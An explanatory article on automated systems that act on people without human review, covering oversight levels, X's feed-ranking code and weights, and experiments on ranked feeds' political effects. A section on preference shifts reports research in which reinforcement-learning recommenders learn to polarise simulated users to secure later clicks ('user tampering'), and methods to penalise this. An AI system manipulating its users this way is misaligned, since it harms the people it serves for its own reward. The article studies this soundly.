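# Narrow AI systems that act on the public without human review

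## What it means to act without human review

Many automated systems act on the public without anyone reviewing the individual action. They order news feeds, lock accounts, publish alerts and drive cars. Most do a single job. The companies and agencies that run them tend to check their overall performance, through tests before launch and statistics afterwards.

A person in a city with driverless taxis can encounter four narrow AI systems that act without human review in an ordinary day. At breakfast, a woman opens a social media app, where a recommender system (software that selects and orders the items each user sees) has put a stranger's complaint about parking above her sister's photographs. Nobody at the company reviewed that order, which is unique to her and will change when she refreshes the screen. At noon, she signs in to a payment app from a new phone and finds her account locked.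 A program scored the login as probable fraud and locked the account without any employee seeing the login, the score or her name. Later, her phone shows a news alert about a small earthquake nearby. Software put a magnitude and a place name from a data feed into a prepared sentence and published it without an editor reading it first. On the way home, she steps into the road and a driverless car brakes for her without a person deciding that it should. Remote staff can help some of these cars when a car sends a request, but this one did not need to send one.

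Engineers had tested all four products and managers had approved them. The lock on her account was still something that no person had considered.

### Narrow systems, with and without machine learning

Each of the four is a narrow system, meaning software or a machine built for one kind of task. It may run on fixed rules or on a learned model, whose behaviour comes from patterns in data. The word "narrow" usually distinguishes one kind of AI from another. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses it for AI that focuses on a specific task, such as classifying images, as opposed to general or superintelligent AI. The definition here is wider, because much of the software that acts on people is not AI in any strict sense. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design standards from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system independently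 carrying out a function that a person used to perform, with no requirement that it learn.

The category has to include rule-based software, since some of the worst cases used no machine learning. A benefits office's software can spread a claimant's yearly income evenly over fortnights, compare the result with what the claimant declared, and send a demand for repayment wherever the two differ. If averaging misstates the income of people with irregular work, it does so for all of them, and the software sends the demands without anyone checking them.

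Failures are generally easier to trace in rule-based systems than in learned models. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, note that rule-based systems are generally transparent, while neither the users nor the developers of a model trained on large datasets can reliably see how an input led to an output. An investigator can therefore read a bad rule and find the faulty line, but may find only a pattern of errors in a large learned model. This difference matters a good deal for repair, but much less to the person whose account is locked. A rule's transparency is also no evidence that anyone read it.

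A product built on a general-purpose language model can also be narrow if it uses the model for only one thing, such as shortening headlines into phone notifications.

### Advice and action

Wood and Rebera give an example that separates advising from acting. Security staff use a learned object detector to flag threats, and it flags an unarmed man. If the detector only advises, somebody looks at the video, sees no weapon, and dismisses the alert. If the same detector is part of a weapon that attacks whatever the detector flags, the error may kill him, possibly out of range of any operator who could have called the weapon off.

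The two detectors have the same model and error rate but different action sets. A system's action set is everything it is technically able to do to people or things. The advisory detector can draw a box on a screen, while the armed one can fire. The action set includes actions that the system's operator does not intend. For example, if a company intends its fraud program only to lock accounts, but the program's permissions also let it close them, then closing accounts is part of the action set.

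Advice can be close to action when a system filters the options a person sees. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) observe in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that fetching options seems a lesser function than selecting one, until the machine filters the options and the person has no other way to find out what they were. A ranked feed fits this description, so ranking is better treated as action than as advice. Users choose what to read, but they cannot choose a post that never reached their screen, and nobody approved leaving it out.

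A system's advice is also, in effect, an action when the person who receives it has no real chance to disagree. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee used the term "quasi-automation" for processes in which somebody looks at each case for three to five seconds. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it, makes such a brief check even less useful.

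### Four positions for a person

Human review means that a person examines an individual action and has the information, time and authority to change it. A cursory glance does not qualify. Baum and Laux (2026) similarly say in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that occupying the right place in the process is not enough without capacities, information and authority. "Human oversight" is a looser term. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses it for any mechanism through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. By that definition, a manager who reads a weekly chart of account locks is exercising a form of oversight, even though she has not reviewed any individual lock.

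Actions fall into four groups, depending on when, if ever, a person can intervene. In the locked account example, prior review means that an analyst must approve each lock before it takes effect. In the second group, the program applies locks by default while an analyst watches and can cancel any of them. In later review, an analyst examines a lock afterwards because the customer appealed, the company drew a sample, or a regulator started an investigation. In the fourth group, no analyst is involved, and the lock stays until a timer or another program removes it.

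Baum and Laux compare the analyst who approves each action to a gate and the analyst who watches to a switch. The system produces no output without the gate's contribution, while the switch can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. A practical way to tell which role an analyst has is to ask what happens when they go home early. No accounts get locked if the analyst is a gate, whereas every proposed lock goes through if the analyst is a switch.

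The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) reported that automation had already created more and more monitoring jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Some processes are also too fast for any human to step in, and Wood and Rebera cite high-frequency trading as an example.

Later review has a different weakness, because how much it can fix depends on what the action has already done. An appeal can restore an account but cannot reverse a collision. Somebody also has to notice the action. The woman can complain about the lock because she knows about it, but she has never seen the feed she might have had. Baum and Laux point out that periodic checks of logs correct the system's future behaviour but do not change decisions already made.

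People's role can differ between functions of the same machine. In an example from the same paper, a car waits for the driver's confirmation before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. Calling the whole car "supervised" or "autonomous" therefore gives the reader very little information.

The common terms for human review describe a person's position relative to a loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report on autonomous weapons, gives the standard definitions. A robot with a human in the loop selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts with no human input or interaction. These terms correspond to review before the action, during it, and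 not at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a different third term, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance.

The terms are useful, but they overstate human control. Human Rights Watch itself counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous when supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the loop metaphor itself. In robotics the loop is real, because sensors send readings to a controller, which sends instructions back to motors. A deployed decision system usually has no such return path. In everyday speech, being "in the loop" means being kept informed. A company can therefore say that a human is in the loop when that person only receives reports, and let the public assume the person is in control. The objection seems right, and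 asking where the person is in the process and what they can change avoids the problem.

### The ten-level scale

The best-known attempt to grade these arrangements comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous robots were not available for that work, so Sheridan and Verplank set out the ways an operator and a computer could divide it. Later writers nearly always use a condensed version of their three-page table. The table below paraphrases that version, which Johnson and colleagues reproduce. The last column, added here, relates the levels to the four positions.

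| Level | What the computer does | Where the operator stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Chooses |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Before the action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Watching |
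| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | After, if at all |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked | After, if at all |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it "decides to" | After, if at all |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the operator | Nowhere |

At level 5, the fraud program proposes a lock and an analyst must approve it. At level 6, the program notifies the analyst that it will lock the account in, say, ten minutes unless the analyst objects, so only the locks that someone examines in time get prior review. At level 10, the program locks the account without involving an analyst. The levels are not evenly spaced. Baum and Laux locate a break between levels 5 and 6, where the person's role changes from approving locks to stopping them, and a lock goes ahead if the person doesn't respond.

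Johnson and colleagues argue more broadly that the scale mixes reasoning, deciding and acting, and that its order is doubtful, since informing the operator may matter more than starting the action, depending on the action. They add that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. They also note that the 1978 table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Researchers went on to apply it to whole systems, and Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

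The original restriction to a single step is useful here because human review also concerns single steps. A more serious gap is that the human on the scale is always the operator. The scale leaves out the woman with the locked account, who learns the same thing whether the system runs at level 7 or level 10.

### What people still decide

Even at level 10, people have settled a great deal in advance. Managers at the social media company chose what the feed should maximise. Somebody at the payment company set the fraud score above which the program locks an account. An editor chose the smallest earthquake worth an alert, and the car's engineers set the distance at which it brakes. Narrow systems of this kind also don't invent their own aims. Adewumi and colleagues use a scale with three levels of autonomy: a system achieves set objectives, adapts to changes in its environment or, at the top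 level, develops its own objectives. These four systems stay below the top level.

People also set the budgets, which explain much of why review is missing. Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that the payment company handles ten million logins a day and its threshold locks one in a thousand, or 10,000 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing the locks would take about 830 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 104 analysts. At four seconds each, it would take about 11 hours, which two people could manage. A company that wants to say a human looks at every lock, but doesn't want to hire a hundred analysts, will end up allowing about four seconds for each review.

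Setting a threshold is real control, and Baum and Laux count it as a form of human involvement when people can revisit the setting after seeing how the system behaves. The person who sets it judges whether the range of permitted decisions is acceptable, without judging each decision as a reviewer would. Such aggregate supervision handles large volumes well but, in the words of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, "sees individual harm late". If one account lock in twenty is a mistake, the company's chart shows that 95 per cent are correct, while 500 customers a day cannot get at their money.

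All these systems lack human review of individual actions, but such review is not always desirable. The web page *Human Agency and Oversight* repeats a 2019 text by the European Commission's expert group on AI, which judged that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". For example, a car that waited for a person's permission to brake would be worse than one that braked on its own.

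### Five questions to ask of each system

How much the absence of review matters depends on facts that differ from system to system. Five questions bring most of them out.

1. What can it do? The answer is the whole action set, including anything the owner never meant the system to use. A feed can reorder and omit, while a car can kill.
2. How many people does it reach? A car endangers those near it, although a whole fleet may run the same software. A change to a ranking formula can reach every user of a platform on the same day.
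3. How fast does it act? This covers the time a single action takes and also the number of actions the system completes before anyone notices a fault.
4. Can the act be undone? An analyst can lift a lock in a moment, but the rent that bounced in the meantime is another matter. A correction to a false alert will miss some of the people who read the alert.
5. Who can stop it? There should be an identifiable person with the authority and the technical means, and it matters whether that person can halt one action or only the entire system.

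The last two questions also arise in law. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarises the EU's AI Act as calling for the ability to intervene in, reverse and override what a system does.

The answers affect where to assign the available human reviewers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching the type of oversight to the stakes, with aggregate supervision for approving a system, monitoring for its daily operation, and individual approval for actions above a certain value or involving vulnerable people. This is sensible, but monitoring is the hardest part because it requires a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones. For example, a customer's login from a new phone and a thief's login with a stolen password are both unusual.

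## How a recommender system decides what people see

The recommender system used a record of users' past behaviour to rank the stranger's complaint about parking above the sister's photographs. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (Sun, 2026) sorts such systems by their aims. A shop's recommender aims for purchases, while a social feed aims mainly for engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time.

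X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest large platform to study because it has published much of the code behind "For You", the default feed in its app. It released a version in 2023 and a rebuilt one in stages during 2026. Many of the details below come from outsiders who read that code, some with the help of AI tools, and these readers disagree on some points.

### Gathering candidates

A platform holds far more posts than it could score for each user, so the system starts by gathering a few thousand candidates. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, describes two sources of candidates in *X For You Feed Algorithm*, which accompanied the January 2026 code. One supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other uses a learned model to find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The model represents the user and each post as lists of numbers and looks for a good match.

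Recent behaviour directly affects this search, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code. The system also keeps a longer-lasting representation of each user, so a burst of clicks on football should change the candidates without erasing older interests. xAI's *x algorithm*, which describes the May 2026 version, lists further inputs, including the topics a user follows, the user's IP address and the posts the system has already served.

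The search stage makes the largest cut, from everything on the platform to a few thousand posts. A post it misses never gets a score, however well it would have done.

### Predicting reactions and adding them up

For each candidate, a model estimates how likely the user is to react in various ways. The 2023 model predicted 15 kinds of engagement, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page about that code. These included welcome reactions, such as a like or a reply, and unwelcome ones, such as a report to the moderators. Later versions seem to predict more. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found 22 weighted actions in the May 2026 code, while *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August code.

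None of these numbers estimates whether a post is true, or whether the user will be glad to have read it. The system combines them into a ranking score, the number by which it orders items for that user:

ranking score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each reaction)

The model learns from data to estimate how likely a user is to like, reply to or report a post, but people choose the weight each action gets. *Engagement Weight Calculator* lists weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply in Twitter's 2023 code. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists −369 for reporting a post.

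Suppose that post A is the sister's photographs and post B is the complaint about parking, with these invented probabilities:

| Reaction | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: contribution | Post B: probability | Post B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 4% | 0.540 |
| Report | −369 | 0% | 0 | 0.05% | −0.185 |
| Ranking score | | | 0.185 | | about 0.38 |

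The complaint ranks above the photographs, although the user is half as likely to like it and more likely to report it. Replies add more to its score than everything else in the table. The risk of a report cancels about a third of what likes and replies add, and that risk would have to double, to about one in a thousand, for the photographs to rank higher.

The reply weight is somewhat uncertain. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, used a file in the same release and put a reply at 27 times a repost and a like at half a repost. With those figures, the complaint would win by even more.

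The formula applies these weights to the chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not to the number of likes or reports the post has received. In the August 2026 code, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a report −234, which people often misread to mean that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that rare reactions need large weights to affect the total at all. Many actual reports may still harm a post in other ways, such as through moderation or the data used for later training.

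### Adjusting, filtering and displaying

The system then adjusts the sum to produce the final score. In the August 2026 code, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, it multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75. It applies the same discount to replies and reposts from accounts the user follows, but not to those accounts' original posts. If one author has several candidate posts, the highest-scoring one keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5 per cent, and the rest keep progressively less, down to a minimum of 25 per cent. The system can also move one little-seen post by a small account up to around fifteenth place, and a further step spaces out similar posts.

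These adjustments can decide the order in which posts appear. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* gives the August weight of a reply as 5, well below the 2023 figure. With the August weights and the same probabilities, the photographs score 0.100 and the complaint 0.108. But the complaint comes from a stranger, so the discount lowers its score to 0.081, which puts the photographs ahead.

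Filtering removes posts that the system should not show. Examples in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, a blog post with extracts from the company's 2023 description of its system, include posts from accounts the user has blocked and posts the user has already seen. In the August 2026 code, 50 posts survive the ranking and 35 reach the feed. The other 15 are spares for posts that fail a final visibility check, which can allow a post, put it behind a warning or drop it.

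The visibility check is stricter for strangers' posts, which face 26 rules that do not apply to posts from accounts the user follows. Some of these rules rely on spam detectors that engineers have tuned to catch as much spam as possible, so they also catch innocent posts. X seems to accept that error for strangers' posts, but not for posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow. As a result, a post can appear as normal to the author's followers but be missing from everyone else's feed.

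At the display stage, the system inserts advertisements and may reorder ordinary posts so that the advertisements appear next to suitable ones. It also stores scored candidates for three minutes, so a user who refreshes within that time may get a selection from the same pool without the system making new predictions.

### Logging the reactions and retraining

As the woman scrolls, the app records what it showed her and what she did. Engineers then retrain the prediction model on these logs, so her reactions help determine its later predictions for her and people like her. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* argues that this data matters much more than the code. Two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

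The logs are a poor record of what people want. They contain no reactions to posts that the system never showed. They also reflect the order of the feed, since people click more on posts near the top. Sun adds that such data records what a user interacted with but not why. The log can record an angry reply and a friendly one simply as replies, and the 2023 formula gave both the same weight of 13.5.

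### What X has released and what it withholds

The 2023 release let outsiders see the structure of the ranking, but the NYU centre found key parameters, feature sets and model weights missing or abstracted, along with the data. ("Model weights" here means the numbers inside the prediction model. They are different from the reaction weights in the formula.)

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Musk promised a fuller version in January 2026, with updates every four weeks. The code that followed kept the weighted sum but replaced features that engineers had designed by hand with a new prediction model, based on the same kind of neural network as xAI's language model Grok. Researchers object in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the release lacked the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand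 how X works.

Roberg, in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the May update to X's ranking code named more than sixty settings, including the weights for likes and reports, but omitted the file with their values. Readers could see that X penalised reported posts, but not by how much.

The August 2026 release filled that gap. According to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, it includes the weights, the filters and the core ranking code, and X let outside specialists review it beforehand. X's product chief, Keith Coleman, said people could run some of the systems themselves, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began a pilot that lets some users check whether their accounts or posts have labels that limit their visibility.

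X still withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. X says that publishing them would help spammers and other bad actors. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the systems prevents outsiders from checking one of the main reasons a post might disappear. Outsiders also cannot tell from the release whether X's servers run the published code.

Published weights also go out of date. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an X user named Mick compared successive versions of the algorithm with AI assistance. By this unverified reading, the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −55.72 some months after the August release. Anyone studying the feed's effects therefore needs to know which version the users had.

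### Where people intervene

People control the system most clearly when they choose the weights. For example, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said in August 2026 that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of the posts that provoked them, and that the reply prediction contributed most to this (Engadget, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*). In July, X therefore raised the value of predicted replies to friends' posts.

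Bier described the change as a "15x boost", but in the published code it looks more like an addition of 15 to the base weight of 5, making it 20, four times the usual value. The boost applies to original posts when the user and the author follow each other. If posts A and B both came from such friends, A's score would rise from 0.100 to 0.250 and B's from 0.108 to 0.708. The change favours friends over strangers, but among friends' posts it still favours B, the one that starts an argument. Bier said that ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger) had fallen by an order of magnitude, but X has not published data to support this.

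Companies usually choose between settings by running A/B tests, which give a random group of users a changed version and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) notes that platforms routinely run such tests to maximise engagement and that outside researchers have only restricted access to the results. Live tests are hard to replace because, as Sun points out, standard measures of accuracy on past data correlate weakly, or even negatively, with A/B results and users' satisfaction.

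Employees can also demote a post or an account by hand, or write a rule against a class of posts. For example, the August code contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that keeps certain posts out of recommendations to comply with electoral law. A manual demotion comes closest to human review because somebody may have read the post, but that person has not seen any of the feeds that the demotion reorders.

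People choose the weights, judge the tests and demote some posts, but nobody reviews the individual rankings. The speed and volume make it impossible to review them beforehand. A single fresh feed requires 44,000 predictions, one for each of 22 reactions to each of 2,000 candidate posts. Later review is possible in principle, since a company could reconstruct a feed from its logs. But while an account lock can be judged right or wrong by who was logging in, a feed has no correct order, so a reviewer could check only whether the system followed its weights.

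### The claim that rankers learn to change their users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system that maximises clicks can change users' preferences as well as predict them. People with predictable tastes are easier to supply with things to click on, and Russell suggested that people with more extreme political views are more predictable. The system would only have to find, by trial and error, that some sequences of posts lead to more clicks later. It would not need to understand politics or intend to persuade anyone.

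In an invented example, a user clicks on 10 per cent of moderate posts and 6 per cent of angry ones. After she has seen five angry posts, her taste changes and she clicks on 20 per cent of those that follow. A hundred moderate posts produce 10 clicks on average. A hundred angry posts produce 19.3, with 0.3 from the first five and 19 from the rest. A system that maximises total clicks should therefore choose the angry posts, even though they get fewer clicks at first.

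Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, which can include results that arrive much later. A recommender system trained this way can learn to change users' views so that its later recommendations succeed more reliably, which *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans, 2023) calls "user tampering". In the paper's simulation of a political news feed, the system consistently used its early recommendations to polarise the simulated users, then had more reliable success with recommendations that matched their new views. The simulation is good evidence that such a system will exploit a way of changing users if one exists, but not of how easily real people change, because the researchers programmed the simulated users' behaviour.

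In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll, Russell and colleagues propose that before deploying a new recommender, designers estimate how it would shift people's preferences. Their method trains a model of users on past interactions, uses it to predict how preferences would develop under the new system, and penalises shifts outside a range the designers consider safe. That range could, for example, be based on how preferences would have developed without the system's interference. In simulations, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulative behaviour and still generated engagement.

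Choosing the baseline is difficult because people's tastes change all the time, partly through what they read. Someone who discovers chess through a feed has undergone an induced preference shift, and so has someone who discovers a conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues' method can estimate the size and direction of a shift, but people still have to decide which shifts are bad.

### Why most rankers need not plan, and how a loop can form anyway

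The main reply to Russell is that many deployed rankers do not work like this. Sun says the field has historically modelled preferences to predict the next click. The weighted sum on X fits that description, since it scores a post by the viewer's likely reactions to that post. Such a system does not plan, so it would not trade clicks now for more clicks later. In the invented example, it would compare 10 per cent with 6 per cent, show the moderate post, and do the same next time.

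The argument that ordinary rankers don't plan is a strong reply to the claim that they deliberately steer their users, but it doesn't cover every platform. In 2019, for example, Google researchers reported that they had tested a recommender trained by reinforcement learning in live experiments on YouTube. Even a ranker that doesn't plan might have a similar effect by accident, through retraining.

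Suppose the woman sees five angry posts for an unrelated reason, perhaps a big news story, and afterwards clicks on 20 per cent of such posts. The log records her clicks, the next version of the model predicts them, and the ranker shows her more angry posts because they are now the best choice for getting the next click. No part of the system was designed to change her, but retraining adapted the system to the change. The real difference from Russell's case is that the ranker would not have given up clicks at first to bring this change about.

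A company's tests can favor long-term effects on users, even when the ranker predicts only their next reaction. If an A/B test runs for two months and the company adopts whichever version produced more engagement over the whole period, it may select a version that changed its users. The longer the test, the more such effects count in the result. Companies publish few results, so it is hard to know from outside whether this happens often.

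A feed can also become more extreme without anybody's preferences changing. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model of a news list ranked by points. An article gets one point when a reader clicks on it, and a bonus if the reader also highlights it, as one might like or share a post. In the strongest setting, the bonus is 100 points. Articles with more points move up the list, and readers click more on articles near the top. A second setting controls personalisation. At its maximum, readers affect only the lists of others on their side of politics.

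The loop arises because readers differ in how active they are. The model assumes, in line with earlier research, that people with extreme views highlight more often. With the full bonus, one highlighted click counts as much as 101 ordinary clicks, so the most active readers largely determine the order of the list. Moderate readers then find more extreme articles at the top and click on them more. In the simulations, what people read becomes more extreme and more divided when the platform rewards highlighting and personalises the list, even though each reader's tendencies stay fixed and the ranking rule makes no predictions. D'Ignazi and colleagues also ran the loop with human participants, and they note that they studied what people consumed and not whether their attitudes changed.

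An increasingly angry feed is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned to manipulate its user. The cause might be a system that plans ahead, a change in the user that retraining picked up, or a points system that lets the most active people set the order for everyone else. To tell these apart, an investigator would need to measure people's preferences outside the feed and know the period over which the company rewards its system. For rankers that predict the next reaction, the retraining loop is the more plausible explanation, because it requires only the ordinary steps of the pipeline. It would also be very hard to catch by reviewing individual rankings, since each would be a reasonable response to the latest data.

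## What experiments show about ranked feeds

Researchers test how ranked feeds affect people by randomly assigning users different feeds, much as platforms do in A/B tests, and then surveying them outside the app. Most of these experiments measure political attitudes. They frequently measure affective polarization, which is hostility towards the opposing party, often by asking people to rate their feelings towards that party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm).

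### Turning the ranking off

In a three-month study during the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023).

Participants spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content. On Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds while uncivil content fell by almost half, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). But Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarization, disagreement over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

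In one of two companion experiments on Facebook, researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds. In the other, they cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change had a measurable effect on polarization.

The researchers offered several explanations, which Iyer collects. Three months may have been too short. Politics is a small part of what most people see on Facebook, and people are hard to persuade in the middle of a presidential campaign. The participants' friends kept their ranked feeds, so ranking could still influence which posts reached participants whose own feeds were not ranked.

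The comparison also had a flaw. After the election, Facebook temporarily changed its ranking to limit false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* argues that these emergency measures reduced misinformation in the feed and that Guess and colleagues did not account for them. For part of the study, then, people with the ranked feed saw less misinformation than they normally would have, so the experiment may understate the effects of ordinary ranking.

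Facebook's owner, Meta, worked with the outside academics on all these studies. Michael Wagner, the professor assigned to evaluate the collaboration, judged the research rigorous but said Meta's influence over the agenda had reduced the researchers' independence.

### Turning the ranking on

The 2020 experiments took the ranked feed away from people who already had it, so they could not measure what happens when someone starts using one. An experiment on X could measure this in 2023, because users could choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed.

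Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active US users through the survey company YouGov, without X's involvement. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the study included two experiments. One turned ranking on for some of the roughly 1,200 chronological users, and the other turned it off for some of the roughly 3,760 users of the ranked feed. The rest kept the feed they had.

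Turning the ranking on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. The researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread). If the scores follow a bell curve, that shift would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Turning the ranking off had no measurable effect on the index.

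The raw percentages make the asymmetry easier to see:

| | Chronological users who stayed | Chronological users switched to ranked | Ranked users who stayed | Ranked users switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Hold a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
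| Follow conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched to the ranked feed ended up close to those who had been using it all along. That would make sense if the long-term users had shifted the same way earlier, but the raw figures can't prove that they did, since the chronological users were also older and better educated on average.

A shortage of participants is unlikely to explain why turning the ranking off had no effect, because that half of the study had three times as many people as the other. After seven weeks on the ranked feed, people held somewhat different views about Trump's legal troubles and the war in Ukraine. But neither turning the ranking on nor turning it off affected partisanship or affective polarization (how much people dislike the other side), and the estimates for both were precise.

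The shift seems to have happened mostly among Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected. Gauthier and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because their sample was too small to test differences between groups reliably.

### Why turning it off did not undo the change

Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both their chronological and ranked feeds. Posts from news organisations made up 27 per cent of the chronological feeds but 11 per cent of the ranked ones. Ranking raised the share of posts from political activists from about 22 to 27 per cent, conservative posts from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent, and liberal posts from 32 to 33 per cent. The ranked feeds still contained nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, but most of the political posts that ranking added were conservative.

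Gauthier and colleagues propose that the effect lasted because people followed accounts that the ranked feed had shown them. Suppose a man switches from the chronological feed to the ranked one, sees a post by an activist he has never heard of, and follows her. If he later switches back, he will still see her posts, because the chronological feed shows everyone he follows.

A chronological feed depends only on whom a person follows, so the researchers checked this by comparing the chronological feeds of both groups, including the ones the ranked group had but weren't using. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who spent the summer on the ranked one had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who did not. Turning the ranking off made no such difference, because people kept following the same accounts.

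The same mechanism could reconcile the X study with the earlier ones on Facebook and Instagram. The 2020 participants had already used ranked feeds, so they may already have added the friends, groups and pages that the ranking helped them find. A chronological feed would reorder posts from those sources without removing them. If so, the 2020 experiments correctly measured the effect of turning the ranking off, but it was a mistake to infer that turning it on had never had an effect.

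The accounts people follow are a plausible but unproven explanation for the asymmetry. People who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways that no survey captured, such as wanting more control over what they read, and might therefore react differently to the same posts. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they acknowledge that unmeasured differences could contribute to it. The paper claims only that followed accounts help explain the asymmetry, but a less careful press release from one of the researchers' universities, the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), states that they explain it. X and Facebook may also simply have different effects, as their content and owners differ.

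If the mechanism is right, some of the ranking's influence will remain in the list of accounts a user follows even after the user turns the ranking off.

The conservative direction of the shift does not show that X intended it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the ranking promoted whatever was engaging, which at that time and place happened to be more conservative. An earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the platform. But Gauthier and colleagues think an owner's preferences can affect the results, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

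### Changing what the ranking favours

Comparing ranked and chronological feeds can't identify which posts matter, because the feeds differ in too many ways. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) isolated one kind of post, those expressing antidemocratic attitudes, in a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. They described it in a preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published the study the following year.

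Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed and reordered it before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds were unchanged, and the changes began after three days of baseline measurements.

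People who saw fewer hostile posts finished 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, while people who saw more finished 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with ranges from almost zero to more than four degrees.

The two changes had effects of similar size, although the first cut participants' exposure to hostile posts by about 91 per cent and the second raised it by only 23 per cent. Adding a few hostile posts may have as large an effect as removing many, or the estimates may be too rough to compare.

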